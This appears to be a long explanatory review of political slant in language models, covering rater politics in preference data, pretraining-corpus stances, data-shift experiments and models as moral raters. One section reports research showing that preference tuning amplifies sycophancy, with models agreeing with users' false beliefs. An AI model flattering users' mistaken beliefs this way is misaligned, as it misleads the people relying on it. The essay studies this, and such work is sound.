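Ali and colleagues studied whether raters of different politics judge a language model's text differently. They gave Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an unfiltered model from 2023, questions related to gender, many of them hostile. They sometimes also told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. Between September 2024 and January 2025, 1,095 participants each rated five of the resulting 1,761 prompt–response pairs, in English or German.

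The researchers aimed for a politically balanced sample, but about 54 per cent of participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 27 per cent chose the centre and 19 per cent were conservative or rather conservative. In Germany, "liberal" often means free-market politics, which may make the comparison less clear if German participants understood the word that way.

Raters disagreed about 85.3 per cent of the pairs, with little variation between the five qualities. This figure can overstate conflict because the researchers counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, even "agree" against "strongly agree". Each pair had 3.1 raters on average, and three people who picked options at random would differ 96 per cent of the time. Alpha is a better measure of disagreement, and it was low for toxicity even among raters with the same politics.

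The researchers reduced the five options to disagree, neutral and agree, then fitted an ordinal regression to see which raters gave higher ratings. The regression estimates how the odds of choosing a higher category change with a rater's politics, holding country, gender, age and ethnicity constant. The table gives the odds for conservatives divided by the odds for liberals, with approximate confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values.

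| Quality | Odds ratio, conservative to liberal | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.8 to 1.1 |

Conservatives were more likely to find the answers sensitive (thoughtful, encouraging and open) and emotionally aware. The full regression tables put the difference at 27.9 per cent for sensitivity and 27.1 per cent for emotional awareness. The paper's results section also gives 27.9 per cent for sensitivity, but its abstract gives that figure for emotional awareness.

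The phrase "27.9% higher" matters more than the mix-up because it suggests that an average of 3 became 3.8, when the figure describes odds. If a liberal has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing that an answer is sensitive, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.279 gives a conservative a 56 per cent chance, a noticeable but modest difference of six percentage points.

Politics had no significant effect on the other three qualities, but the intervals don't rule one out. Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of calling an answer toxic, which the researchers treat as a real difference. The interval for conservatives' toxicity ratings includes an effect of that size.

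### What an average difference can hide

The regression contains only main effects, so it estimates one shift for conservatives across all the answers. Quite different habits can produce the same average. In this invented example, the numbers are the amounts by which conservatives' ratings exceed liberals' in log-odds, for equal numbers of two kinds of answer:

| Invented pattern | Answers in a Republican voice | Answers focused on equality | Average |
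|---|---|---|---|
| Generous to everything | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Generous to their own side | +0.60 | −0.12 | +0.24 |
| Opposite effects that cancel | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |

A main-effects model estimates only the last column of the table. In the first row, the groups differ only in how severely they rate. In the second, conservatives favour answers from their own side, but the regression result is the same as in the first. In the third, politics affected every rating, but the shifts cancel out, so the result would appear as "no effect of politics on toxicity". Sap and colleagues found shifts in opposite directions on different posts, so cancellation is a serious possibility here.

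The regression gave each participant and each context its own average level. This accounts for participants who score everything high and contexts that attract high scores, but not for the possibility that conservatives favour particular answers. Adding an interaction between the rater's politics and the instruction that produced the answer would test for this. The instructions are a rough measure of slant that doesn't depend on the raters, and the researchers have published their data.

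### Training on liberal or conservative ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained models on the ratings to see whether such differences carry over to the models. They used direct preference optimisation to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One version of each model was trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on the same number of conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then marked each of the models' new answers as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

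On average, GPT-4o-mini marked about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware when they came from models trained on liberals' ratings. The exact difference was 0.049, which the paper's summary rounds to 5.0 percentage points. The training did not significantly change toxicity.

The direction of this result is compatible with conservatives' higher ratings for emotional awareness, because in this kind of training the model learns which answers score above others. When the same rater scored both answers, that rater's overall leniency or severity cancels out, so generous ratings need not make the trained model seem more aware.

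The result is therefore weak evidence that liberals and conservatives ranked answers differently, but other explanations are possible. Each participant saw only five answers, so the two groups rated different texts. Conservatives also agreed with one another slightly less about toxicity (alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.39 for liberals). If the same was true of emotional awareness, their ratings would have given the models a weaker signal to learn from.

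The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have biased the result. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, in a check that used two experts and 50 responses. Random mistakes would tend to shrink a real difference, but a judge whose idea of emotional awareness resembles that of liberals would rate the liberal-trained models higher even if conservatives preferred the others. Blind ratings of the new answers by both liberals and conservatives would show whether the five-point difference depends on who is judging.

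### Politics or aggregation?

The other training experiments mostly measured toxicity, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 1. These differences share a scale:

| Choice in training | Extra reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO, another training method | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
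| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |

The paper's 53 per cent advantage for keeping disagreement compares a reduction of 0.242 with all ratings to one of 0.158 with majority votes. This does not by itself show that the majority vote discarded useful information from dissenting raters, because averaging also merges the ratings into one label per answer, and it achieved a reduction of 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all.

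Majority voting itself seems to be the weakness. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, so their majority vote was often little better than picking one rater. The results are consistent with this, since picking a rater at random gave a reduction of 0.146. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed gave a reduction of just 0.039, probably in part because there were so few of them.

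The figure was 0.242 for the five-point scale, 0.225 for the three-point scale and 0.198 for the binary scale, which gives the five-point scale a 22 per cent advantage over the binary one. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original options. They also dropped neutral ratings from the binary version, which left it with less data. The results might have differed if participants had answered a yes-or-no question.

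Whether the raters' politics or the method of combining their ratings mattered more depends on how the two are compared. The raw difference is larger for the method (0.084) than for politics (0.049), but the first is on a graded toxicity scale and the second is a share of answers, each marked yes or no. As a proportion of what training on all the ratings achieved for the same quality, the difference is larger for politics (0.049 of 0.083, or 59 per cent) than for the method (0.084 of 0.242, or 35 per cent).

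Neither calculation shows whether politics or aggregation has the larger influence. The researchers did not train models on liberals' and conservatives' toxicity ratings, because politics had no significant effect on those ratings. To compare the two influences, they would need to vary both together and measure the same outcome. On toxicity alone, the table supports the narrower claim that averaging the ratings or keeping them all, instead of taking a majority vote, mattered more than whether they came from women or men.

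### How preference tuning amplifies a tilt

A modest lean among raters can become a much larger one in the model they train. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for one kind of lean, agreement with a false belief in the user's prompt. Take a prompt x, such as a question that assumes climate change is a hoax, and sort the answers that the model might give before preference tuning into those that agree (A = 1) and those that correct the mistake (A = 0). When tuning is light, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward:

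E[r(x, y) | A = 1] > E[r(x, y) | A = 0]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and E is the average over the answers the untuned model would give. For tuning of any strength β, the exact condition replaces r with e^(βr). The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, so under strong tuning a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to meet the condition.

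Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, whichever two answers they compare. The fitted gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before tuning would agree 39 per cent of the time after tuning with β = 1, and 76 per cent with β = 5, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement. Light tuning changes a model much less if it almost never agreed beforehand, because very small odds stay small when multiplied by a small factor.

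Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in reward back to the raters. Let P be the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their preferences, the average reward gap is positive exactly when

B(x) = average of ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] > 0

over all such pairs. A simple majority for agreement is not enough. If agreeing answers win 60–40 against nine out of ten corrections but lose 99–1 to the tenth, they win 54 per cent of comparisons overall. The average is still slightly negative (−0.09), so light tuning would make agreement rarer. One very persuasive correction can outweigh many weak ones.

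To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made agreement more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

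They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the increase, which is a penalty on answers that agree with false beliefs. In the 60–40 example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the gap. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a program that reliably detects agreement, but a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement.

A model that agrees with users in this way could endorse a liberal's mistake in one conversation and a conservative's in the next, so this agreement is not a lean to the left or the right. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports a similar pattern for opinions, with recent models giving more liberal answers to users who described themselves as liberal and more conservative answers to those who described themselves as conservative. Preference tuning has not been shown to be the cause.

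The raters' own politics can still matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters reward agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, a panel that leans one way politically would reward that side's mistakes more. Their result about tuning also holds for any other feature of an answer. If the feature were a left-leaning slant, the same condition would determine whether tuning made it more common, though they did not test this.

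Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show that training can greatly amplify raters' preference for a feature unrelated to quality. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured first names that Americans associate with Black people. When two answers differed only in the name, the one signed with such a name won about 67 per cent of the votes. A small model used such names in half of its signatures before direct preference optimisation and in 99 per cent afterwards.

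### Combining raters who disagree

The simplest remedy is to recruit a balanced panel. In the earlier example of texts A and B, equal numbers of liberals and conservatives turned a lead of 0.4 into a tie. But Ali and colleagues tried for balance and still had almost three liberals for every conservative, and Sap and colleagues' findings suggest that political labels miss much of what divides raters. Balance also doesn't remove a bias that both sides share, such as a taste for long answers.

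Reweighting adjusts for unequal group sizes after recruitment. For liberals and conservatives to count equally in Ali and colleagues' data, each of the 208 conservatives would need the weight of 2.8 liberals. The weighted result from all 795 people in the two groups would be only about as precise as one from 614 people with equal weights. Any peculiarity of the conservatives who sign up for paid surveys would also count 2.8 times. Reweighting can balance groups that disagree, but it changes little when most groups lean the same way. Ferrara and colleagues tested a method that adjusts group weights during training, and it removed only 4 to 18 per cent of the shift towards the favoured names.

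A developer can instead model each rater's bias. Ferrara and colleagues mark whether an answer has a chosen feature (δ = 1) or not (δ = 0), and give each rater k a number θₖ for how much he or she favours it. The log-odds that rater k prefers answer 1 to answer 2 are then:

r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂)

The last term is a rater-by-text interaction, which a standard reward model leaves out. Including it removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift towards the favoured names. With real raters who liked long answers, it removed about half of the extra length. A simpler version with one shared number for all raters produced almost the same chat models, because a chat model is trained without information about who gave which rating. Separate numbers for each rater did help to predict how that rater would vote.

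Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how raters' biases differ from one another, but not how much of a shared preference is bias and how much is quality. More data cannot remove this limit on the method. Suppose liberals favour a left-leaning answer by 0.8 in log-odds and conservatives favour its right-leaning rival by 0.4. The answers could be equally good and liberals the more biased group, or the left-leaning answer could be better by 0.2 and both groups biased by 0.6 in opposite directions. Both explanations predict the same votes.

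Developers therefore have to choose how often the model should show the feature. They can keep the rate from before preference tuning, which preserves any slant the model already had from its training data, or set a target such as half left and half right. They also need to measure the feature in every answer, which is easy for a name or a word count but much harder for political slant, on which the method is still untested. The method also requires records of who gave each rating, and these records document each rater's biases.

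Keeping the whole distribution of ratings avoids settling disagreements between raters too early. A system could report that 70 per cent of raters found an answer fair and 30 per cent did not, which is more informative than "fair". But a chatbot has to give some answer, and an ordinary reward model trained on every rating still favours the larger group. Separate models for different groups would avoid this, but they might tell each group what it already believes. Some disagreement also comes from careless raters, whose mistakes remain in the data if every rating is kept.

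None of these methods handles a shift that affects most raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, and point out that averaging would not cancel this out. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data.

Developers can also choose a model's political slant openly themselves instead of leaving it to the raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes rewards with a separate score for conservative minus liberal argument, whose weight the developer can raise or lower. The developer still has to choose the weight, but if it is public, people who disagree can challenge that specific choice.

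## Political slant in training data and its link to what models say

Raters adjust a model after it has learned from billions of pages, so even a perfectly balanced panel may be tuning a model that already leans to one side. Most developers keep those pages secret, but Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of models with public training data: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. These families share almost no training data, so a slant common to all three could not come from one shared corpus. The researchers revised the paper in September 2026, and the revised results replace the earlier ones.

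### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The researchers drew random samples from six corpora, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled every document left, neutral or right. The researchers instructed them to consider partisan vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax"), policy positions, and what a document emphasised or left out. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the researchers kept that label. If one model chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. The neutral category includes everything from recipes to centrist editorials.

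| Corpus | Stage and model | Documents | Left or right (%) | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 6.0 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 4.9 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 4.5 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 174,849 | 6.2 | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.6 | 6.28 |
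| Preference pairs | Direct preference optimisation, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 2.3 | 4.46 |

OLMo 3's developers used a smaller, more carefully filtered corpus for mid-training, the last tenth of pre-training computation. The two post-training corpora contain less political content than the others, but that content is much more lopsided. The ratio of 6.28 comes from 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning documents, and its 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.75 to 6.90 accounts only for sampling error.

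Some of that imbalance may reflect ordinary courtesy rather than political views. Common topics in the political part of the fine-tuning data include clusters of words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". If a user asks for an ethnic joke and the example reply is a refusal explaining that stereotypes hurt people, a classifier instructed to treat social justice as a progressive cause may well label the reply left-leaning, even though many conservatives would also have refused.

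### Stances on eight issues

Ceron and colleagues measured the political stance of training documents and of model answers on the same eight policy issues, because a count of left and right documents cannot be compared directly with a model's answers. They tested the models with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, including a negation and a reversal, combined each wording with 12 different instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is its average agreement, with the sign reversed for statements that oppose the policy, and ranges from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour). A model that keeps changing its answer scores near 0.

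For the documents, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each one supported or opposed each policy, and the stance of a corpus is:

stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

In The Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, so the difference divided by the total is 0.54. All six corpora leaned the same way on each of the eight issues. On balance, their documents favoured social welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. They opposed free-market economics, spending restraint and limits on migration, and weakly opposed tougher law and order. The models' output mostly leaned the same way as the corpora.

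### What a correlation of 0.88 can support

Across seven pairings of a model with a corpus, the correlation between the model's stances and the corpus's averaged 0.88. Five of the pairings involve stages of OLMo 3, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and only 0.66 for Pythia, which was not significant, perhaps because Pythia gave so many unusable answers. If each model family is counted once, the average falls to about 0.82.

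Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one per issue. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. The stances of the pre-training corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon 2 would probably match The Pile about as well as its own corpus. These figures therefore can't show that a model's stances come from the particular text it was trained on.

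The wording of the issues raises the correlation further. The left-leaning position is to support the policy on four issues and to oppose it on the other four, so any left-leaning model or corpus will score positive on the first four and negative on the rest. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue, whatever its training data contained, would have a correlation of 0.90 with the published counts for The Pile, compared with 0.66 for Pythia. A harder test would recode the issues so that a positive score always meant left, then check whether models lean furthest left on the issues where their data do.

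The evidence shows only that the data lean left in three families, and that the models mostly do too. Ceron and colleagues describe this link as an association, not a causal estimate. A model cannot have influenced its own pre-training corpus, but fine-tuning data often contain answers by earlier models, whose lean may have come before the lean of the data.

### How far to trust the ratios

The researchers tested the left–neutral–right classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. It correctly identified 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, and it classified most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. By itself, this error makes the corpora look more balanced than they are. Correcting for it would multiply the left-to-right ratios by 0.75/0.59, or 1.27, and raise Dolma 3's from 1.77 to about 2.25.

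False alarms could matter more. When the classifier called a news article left-leaning it was right 83 per cent of the time, and for right-leaning articles 80 per cent. But more than 60 per cent of those test articles really were political, whereas the classifier called at least 93 per cent of the documents in every training corpus neutral. With so many neutral documents, a small error rate produces many false alarms:

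labelled left = (share found × truly left) + (error rate × neutral)

In this invented corpus of 100,000 documents, the two sides are equal:

| Invented corpus | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Truly political documents | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Found by the classifier (59% and 75%) | 1,180 | 1,500 |
| Neutral documents mislabelled (2% and 0.5% of 96,000) | 1,920 | 480 |
| Total labelled | 3,100 | 1,980 |

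The measured ratio is 1.57, although the true ratio is 1. By the same arithmetic, a balanced corpus would produce the 1.77 reported for Dolma 3 if the classifier labelled about two more of every hundred neutral documents as left than as right. It mislabelled 14 per cent of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since only 6 per cent of Dolma 3 received any political label, but nobody has measured it. If the classifier mislabelled equal numbers of neutral documents as left and right, the errors would pull the ratio towards 1 and hide part of a real imbalance.

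The classifiers are also language models, so they carry any slant they learned in training. They may treat progressive wording as neutral and conservative wording as partisan, which would lower the measured ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages. The classifiers missed many left-leaning articles, which is consistent with this explanation. The instructions could raise the ratio if they lead a model to label any page on emissions rules or minority rights as left-leaning.

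A second check used the web addresses of news outlets. The researchers classed 74 of 94 large American outlets as left-leaning, and those 74 supplied between 80 and 86 per cent of the group's documents. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the figure would have been about 79 per cent. The researchers call this estimate classifier-free, but they applied it only to documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. A more convincing check would have people of both parties read a few hundred random documents from each political category and report how many belong there.

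These corpora still seem more likely than not to lean left, because two imperfect methods agree that they do and the best-documented error leads to an undercount of left-leaning text. The narrow confidence intervals greatly understate the uncertainty about the size of the imbalance.

### Experiments that change the data

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether slanted text causes slanted answers. They continued the pre-training of two small, older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements scored from −10 to +10. The models generally moved in the expected direction. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most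 shifts were far smaller, averaging 0.64 points on social questions for news text, and more data or longer training did not produce extreme models.

The best recent experiment concerns favour towards a government rather than left-right slant. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched a public training corpus for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who filtered by web address would miss them.

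They then continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or random web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles and the usual post-training, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets also raised favourability, but less. Without those controls, the whole change would have looked like an effect of propaganda, but some of it came from learning more Chinese. The result also shows that slant added before post-training can survive it, at least when the post-training is in another language.

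In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users with different politics argue with a model for five turns, and recorded whether the model accepted each argument. A left-leaning and a right-leaning user might both oppose a tax rise, the first as a burden on workers and the second as state overreach. When the two users took the same position, four open models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-leaning user's argument.

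The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on either 52,304 Wikipedia articles or the articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Left–right gap after Wikipedia (points) | Left–right gap after Grokipedia (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The choice of encyclopedia removed the gap in both models. Politics is the obvious explanation, but the two encyclopedias may also differ in tone and length, and matching by subject does not control for those differences.

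Much smaller amounts of text can shift a model's politics if all of it leans the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers were dry, defensible and free of party names. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, which the answers never mentioned, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. On a test of extreme left-wing content scored from 0 to 1, the left-leaning version's score rose from 0.11 to 0.37. But the right-leaning version's score also rose, to 0.31, so part of the change may be a general loss of caution.

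In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both models answered political questions differently from the original model, but their answers were mostly similar to each other and showed no clear lean. Comparing a single slanted model only with its starting point is therefore weak evidence of the slant's effect. Researchers also need a second model trained on equivalent text with the opposite slant, as Graham and colleagues and Feng and colleagues had.

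All these experiments start from a finished or half-finished model, so they show that text can shift a model's lean, but not that text caused the original lean. Testing that would require pre-training models from scratch on data with different political mixtures. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a study could look like, using social stereotypes instead of politics. The study compared more than 780 checkpoints saved during training, including some from models trained on 25 different data mixtures. In one small OLMo model, stereotyped preferences appeared within the first 7 per cent of pre-training and changed little afterwards, even in post-training.

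Their findings also suggest that a political version of the experiment would give messy results. Removing Reddit from one training mixture reduced gender stereotyping on both of their tests, but racial stereotyping rose on one test and fell on the other. Ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 19 percentage points on stereotypes about appearance. An experimenter who trained only one model per political mixture could mistake this random variation for an effect of the data.

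### A left lean from training on facts

A reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning, can acquire a political slant without being trained on political opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts and three sizes of the Pythia language model. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size, left-leaning statements had the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left.

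Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean but did not settle its origin. The first was that the sets of facts contained political content. Searches found such content in about 2 per cent of one set and under 1 per cent of the others, and the lean still appeared after the researchers removed that content. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements share some habit of wording, such as more negations. A simple model based only on short runs of words reproduced the lean on one set of facts but not on the other three.

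A later study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reward models get some of their biases from the pretrained model they are built on. The researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and compared the scores for every possible one-word answer. Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model scored "Love" highest.

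Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and even then both still differed from a third base model, Qwen. Raters' preferences are therefore only part of what a reward model learns, and a model trained on a small set of ratings keeps much of what its base model had already learned.

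This makes pre-training a plausible cause of the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found. All 12 of their models started from Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, where Ceron and colleagues counted 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. But Christian and colleagues measured achievement and relationships, not political lean. To settle this, researchers would have to repeat the truthfulness training on a base model whose pre-training data is known to lean right.

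### Why might models lean left?

Writers on the subject offer four main explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Web text contains more left-leaning writing | The lean exists before post-training and changes with the pre-training mixture |
| Experts' findings more often favour the left | The lean appears on factual questions, fades on questions of value, and reverses where the facts favour the right |
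| Developers train a polite, careful assistant | The lean appears or grows in post-training, and mostly when a test forces a choice |
| Developers choose a political line | Models with similar data differ by company, and a lean can change overnight with new instructions |

The web-text explanation has the most support. OLMo 3 leaned the same way before post-training as after it. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models, with and without post-training, write tweets. On COVID-19, all the models were closer in emotional tone to liberals' tweets than to conservatives', but on abortion they showed no clear tendency. The researchers suspect that COVID-19 text came largely from social media, where liberal views dominate, while the abortion debate has a longer and more balanced record, but they did not examine the training data.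 Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models move left during fine-tuning, which is evidence against the web-text explanation.

Expert consensus explains the models' left lean on some topics better than on others. Publicly available reward models leaned strongly left on climate change, as expert consensus would predict, but they leaned just as strongly left on animal rights, which is mostly a question of values. The models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labour unions, and climate change hardly stood out. Both groups of models favoured the right on taxation. A fairer test would pair factual questions whose answers are awkward for conservatives with questions whose answers are equally well established but awkward for liberals.

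In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model took the left's side on some issues and the right's on others. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that universal public health insurance would be "a disaster". After post-training, it gave arguments on both sides. Tam suggests that the left lean found in other studies may come from questionnaires that don't allow balanced answers.

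Models also lean left in freer formats, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The gap appeared in Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment, where users put forward arguments in open conversation. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on role-play over several turns, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39.

The eighth was xAI's Grok, which averaged −7.8, but its scores varied too much for that average to differ significantly from zero. Grok's result is the most obvious sign that companies' choices matter, but an outsider cannot tell whether it came from different text, different raters or different instructions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes the same difficulty in comparing countries, because a developer's region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating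 its answers all at once.

These explanations can all be partly true, but an experiment could estimate how much each contributes. A developer could pre-train small models on left-heavy, balanced and right-heavy text, apply several kinds of post-training to each, and test every combination with forced-choice and open questions. If the pre-training mixture explained most of the variation, web text would be the main cause. If models with the same post-training ended up alike regardless of their pre-training mixture, the main cause would be the assistant's manner or the developer's position.

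### Two routes from the data to a moral rating

Training-data slant can affect a moral rating by changing the text that is rated. A model trained on more left-leaning text may recommend different things or give different reasons, and liberal and conservative raters may then disagree about its answers. The experiments above measure how training data affects what a model says. Sap and colleagues showed that the effect of raters' politics on their ratings depends on the kind of post, but those posts were written by people rather than models. None of these studies both changed a model's training data and asked people of both parties to rate its moral advice.

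Slant in training data can also change how a model rates text. Feng and colleagues tested something close to this by training their altered versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, all with the same labelled examples. Detectors with left-leaning pre-training scored about 1.5 points higher on average than those with right-leaning pre-training on hate speech against Black people, and about 0.9 points lower on hate speech against white people. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed these differences.

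In the debate experiments too, the model was in effect a judge, deciding whose argument to accept. Elbouanani and colleagues also showed models both sides of real debates from the website Debate.org. The models preferred the left-leaning participant in 61 per cent of eligible comparisons and the right-leaning one in 33 per cent, though the quality of the arguments may partly explain these figures. Slant matters most when the judge is a reward model, because the slant it takes from its own pre-training can reappear in the text of the next chat model trained with it.

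When the same data shapes both the model that writes a text and the model that judges it, the two effects multiply. In the earlier example, a panel imbalance of 0.4 and a difference in slant of 0.6 gave the model's text an unearned lead of 0.12 points. A model judge with a lean of 0.4 in place of the panel would produce the same lead. Halving the judge's lean would reduce the lead to 0.06 points, and also halving the difference in slant would reduce it to 0.03.

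| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data and model answers lean the same way | Correlation over eight issues (Ceron and colleagues) |
| Changing the data changes the model's text | Experiments (Feng and colleagues, Waight and colleagues, Graham and colleagues) |
| The changed text receives different moral ratings from people | Not measured |
| Changing the data changes what a model flags or accepts | Experiments on hate speech and debates (Feng and colleagues, Elbouanani and colleagues) |
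| The base model changes a reward model's scores | Experiment on values, not on left and right (Christian and colleagues) |
| Changing the data changes a model's moral ratings of advice | Not measured |

One experiment could fill both gaps. The Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of the same model could each write advice on a set of moral dilemmas. Both versions, and equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, would then rate all the advice with its source hidden. If each version rated its own advice higher but both groups of people saw little difference between the two sets, the slant would be mainly in the models' ratings. If liberals and conservatives also disagreed about which set was better, the slant would be in the text as well.

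## Language models as raters of moral questions

An experiment of that kind needs thousands of moral ratings, and a model can supply them quickly. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares five leading models with and without extended reasoning, reports that its 3,000 calls cost about 30 dollars and took about an hour. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that some psychologists now use models instead of participants, partly to save time and money and to reduce privacy problems. Developers have similar reasons for using model judges.

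A language model can validly replace human raters only if its ratings match those that a stated group of people would give to the same texts. The group must be more specific than "people in general", because a model can match the average of a balanced panel and agree with neither liberals nor conservatives. "Match" is also ambiguous, because a model may rank texts in the same order as people do but give them different scores, or give the same scores for different reasons.

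Much of the optimism about model raters goes back to a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Researchers have since disagreed about what conclusions that correlation supports.

### A perfect correlation with the wrong scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It doesn't measure whether the scores are the same. In this invented example, on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very good), the model doubles every human rating:

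| Invented example | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a lost wallet | +2 | +4 |
| Holds a door open | +1 | +2 |
| Buys a blue coat | 0 | 0 |
| Jumps a queue | −1 | −2 |
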